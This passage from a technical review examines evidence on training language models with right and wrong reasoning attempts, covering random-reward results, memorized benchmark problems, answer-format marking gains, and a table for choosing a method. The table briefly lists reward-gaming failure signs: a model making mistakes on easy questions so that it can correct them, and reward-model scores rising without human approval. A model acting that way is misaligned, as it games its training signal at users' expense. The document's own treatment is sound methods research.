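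Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. They argue that strong models benefit because more of their attempts are right, so random rewards do less damage. As evidence against contamination, they report that random rewards raised a distilled Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500. But that starting score looks far too low, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for a DeepSeek model of the same type with only 1.5 billion parameters. The Llama model may only have learned to finish within the length limit.

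The result also varies between runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, while accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that don't use clipping. *Mirage or Method?* finds that such surprising results depend on whether the model is already strong at the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

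### Reading studies done on Qwen2.5

Many of the training results in the earlier sections come from Qwen2.5 models. If such a model improves on MATH-500 after training on right and wrong attempts, that is weak evidence that marking them right or wrong mattered, unless a run with random marks does clearly worse. Comparing two training methods on the same model is safer because both can benefit from better formatting and from memory, though one may gain these benefits faster than the other.

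In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.2% on MATH before training, close to the standardized score of 64.3%, so a badly measured starting point doesn't explain its rise to 75.7% after training on wrong attempts alone. But the same model reaches 75.4% without any training when the prompt includes one solved example, so the rise needn't mean that the model learned new maths.

Bi and colleagues' maths result with ReflectRL looks weaker because it depends mostly on Minerva, where their GRPO baseline scored only 19.1%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 30 to 35% on that test for three other versions of the same model trained by reinforcement learning, so a better baseline might have removed most of ReflectRL's 18-point lead there.

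In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues advise checking any RLVR method on several model families. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3-8B, so changing to a newer Qwen model isn't enough. Problems published after the model's release make a better test, and freshly generated ones are better still.

### Gains that come from the answer format

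Tests outside the training subject can overstate the gain if the marking program misses answers in some formats. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after RLVR in maths, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Asked about a runner's speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in an answer box. Both were right, but a marking program that reads only the box gave credit only to the trained model. Across 500 ARC questions, this program measured a gain of 30.6 points. A program that also recognized answers stated in the text measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

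Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the reported gain on such tests came from a change of format. When language models rather than a program read the responses, the figure was 77%. For one pair with 32 billion parameters, it was about 2%. Lyu recommends marking the saved outputs again with a second program, which takes no new training. This would be an easy way to check ReflectRL's large gain on ARC.

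### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether you have access to the model's weights and on who or what can judge an answer. The table is for readers who have already tried correct examples alone and set aside some questions for testing. Where several rows apply, the method that needs the fewest resources should come first, since the others are worth using only if they do better.

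| What you have | Budget | Method to try | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to weights, a few solved examples | Very small | A prompt with correct and flawed chains for other questions | Accuracy on your own test questions falls below that of a prompt with only correct chains |
| No access to weights, a failed attempt at the question you need answered | Very small | A new conversation without the failed attempt | The same wrong answer comes back, so the attempt wasn't the cause |
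| No access to weights, 50 or more questions with known answers | Small | Rules drawn from failed and successful attempts | Scores rise on the questions used to write the rules but not on others |
| Weights, correct solutions, a strong model to write corrections | Moderate | Fine-tuning on mistakes cut at the first error and then corrected | The model starts making mistakes on easy questions so that it can correct them |
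| Weights, an answer checker | Moderate | DPO on the model's own right and wrong chains, with a term that keeps the right ones probable | The log-probability of correct chains falls (likelihood displacement) |
| Weights, an answer checker | Large | RLVR, with both right and wrong attempts | Accuracy with one try rises while success over many tries falls |
| Weights, human raters, no checkable answers | Large | A reward model with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | The reward model's scores rise but new human ratings don't |
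| Step labels, or money to collect them | Large | A step-level verifier that picks the best of several solutions | The verifier picks correct solutions less often than a simple vote does |
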